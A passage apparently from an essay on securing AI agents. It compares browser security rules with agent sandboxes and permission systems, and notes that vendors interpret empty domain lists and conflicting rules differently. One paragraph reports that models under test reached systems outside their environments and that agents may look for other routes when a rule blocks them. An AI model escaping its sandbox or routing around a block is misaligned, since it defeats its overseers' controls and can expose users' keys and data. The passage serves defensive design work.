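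A second weakness of Meta's rule is that it usually relies on human approval when a task needs all three properties. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw, and Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning blindly. Meta also says that following the rule is not sufficient protection.

The browser rule is easier to satisfy than Meta's because Chromium can stop using an unsafe language and keep the feature. It replaced a C++ parser for the JSON data format with one written in Rust, and pages kept working. No similar replacement makes a language model immune to hostile text, so an agent's designer has to give up something the user may want, such as outside documents, private data or a connection. Meta's rule is most useful for deciding which of these to remove, and when.

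### Where the browser comparison weakens

A web page mostly needs data from its own site, so a browser can block its access to other sites' data without breaking the page. But an agent is often useful because it can combine information from a repository, a bug tracker and a company's cloud account. Keeping these sources strictly separate would remove some of that usefulness, as the drop in completed tasks under FIDES showed.

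This is a reason to make access easy to adjust, but not to grant all of it by default. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. The autonomy developers already granted varied more by person than by activity. No single default will suit everyone, so a vendor has to decide whether too little access or too much is easier to correct. Too little is easier, because a developer soon notices a blocked host and can allow it, but may never notice a stolen key.

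The second difference is that an agent's data carry no origin. Ordinary products lack the labels that FIDES and FLOWSH add, so they have to apply the same rules to everything in the sandbox, including the developer's own files and a stranger's library. Browser rules that depend on knowing the source, such as the same-origin policy, therefore transfer less well than rules about processes, addresses and credentials.

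A page's script also does only what somebody programmed it to do, whereas an agent may look for another route when a rule blocks its task. In 2026, laboratories reported that models under test had reached systems outside their environments. A browser-style boundary is still useful against such a model, but the boundary's designer can't assume the model will stop the first time it is blocked.

Finally, the agent vendors share no binding standard. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The proposals variously aimed to require little work from users, define rules formally, and enforce them without relying on a model's judgement, but none fully achieved all three. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or automated review that users could barely inspect or control. Michael and Roesner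 found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

Even basic settings can mean different things in different products, as the empty domain list does in Claude Code and Snowflake's agent. If one rule allows an address and another blocks it, OpenAI's Codex blocks the connection and E2B allows it. A company that moves its rules from one product to another could therefore allow a connection it meant to block, and neither product would report an error.

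Browser makers didn't agree at first either, and Barth's standard on the same-origin policy appeared only in 2011. But browsers must display the same websites, which gives their makers a reason to settle on common rules. Agent vendors have less reason to do so, because most customers' sandbox settings only have to work in one product. Large customers could give them more reason by requiring vendors to interpret empty lists and conflicting rules the same way, starting with the stricter interpretation.
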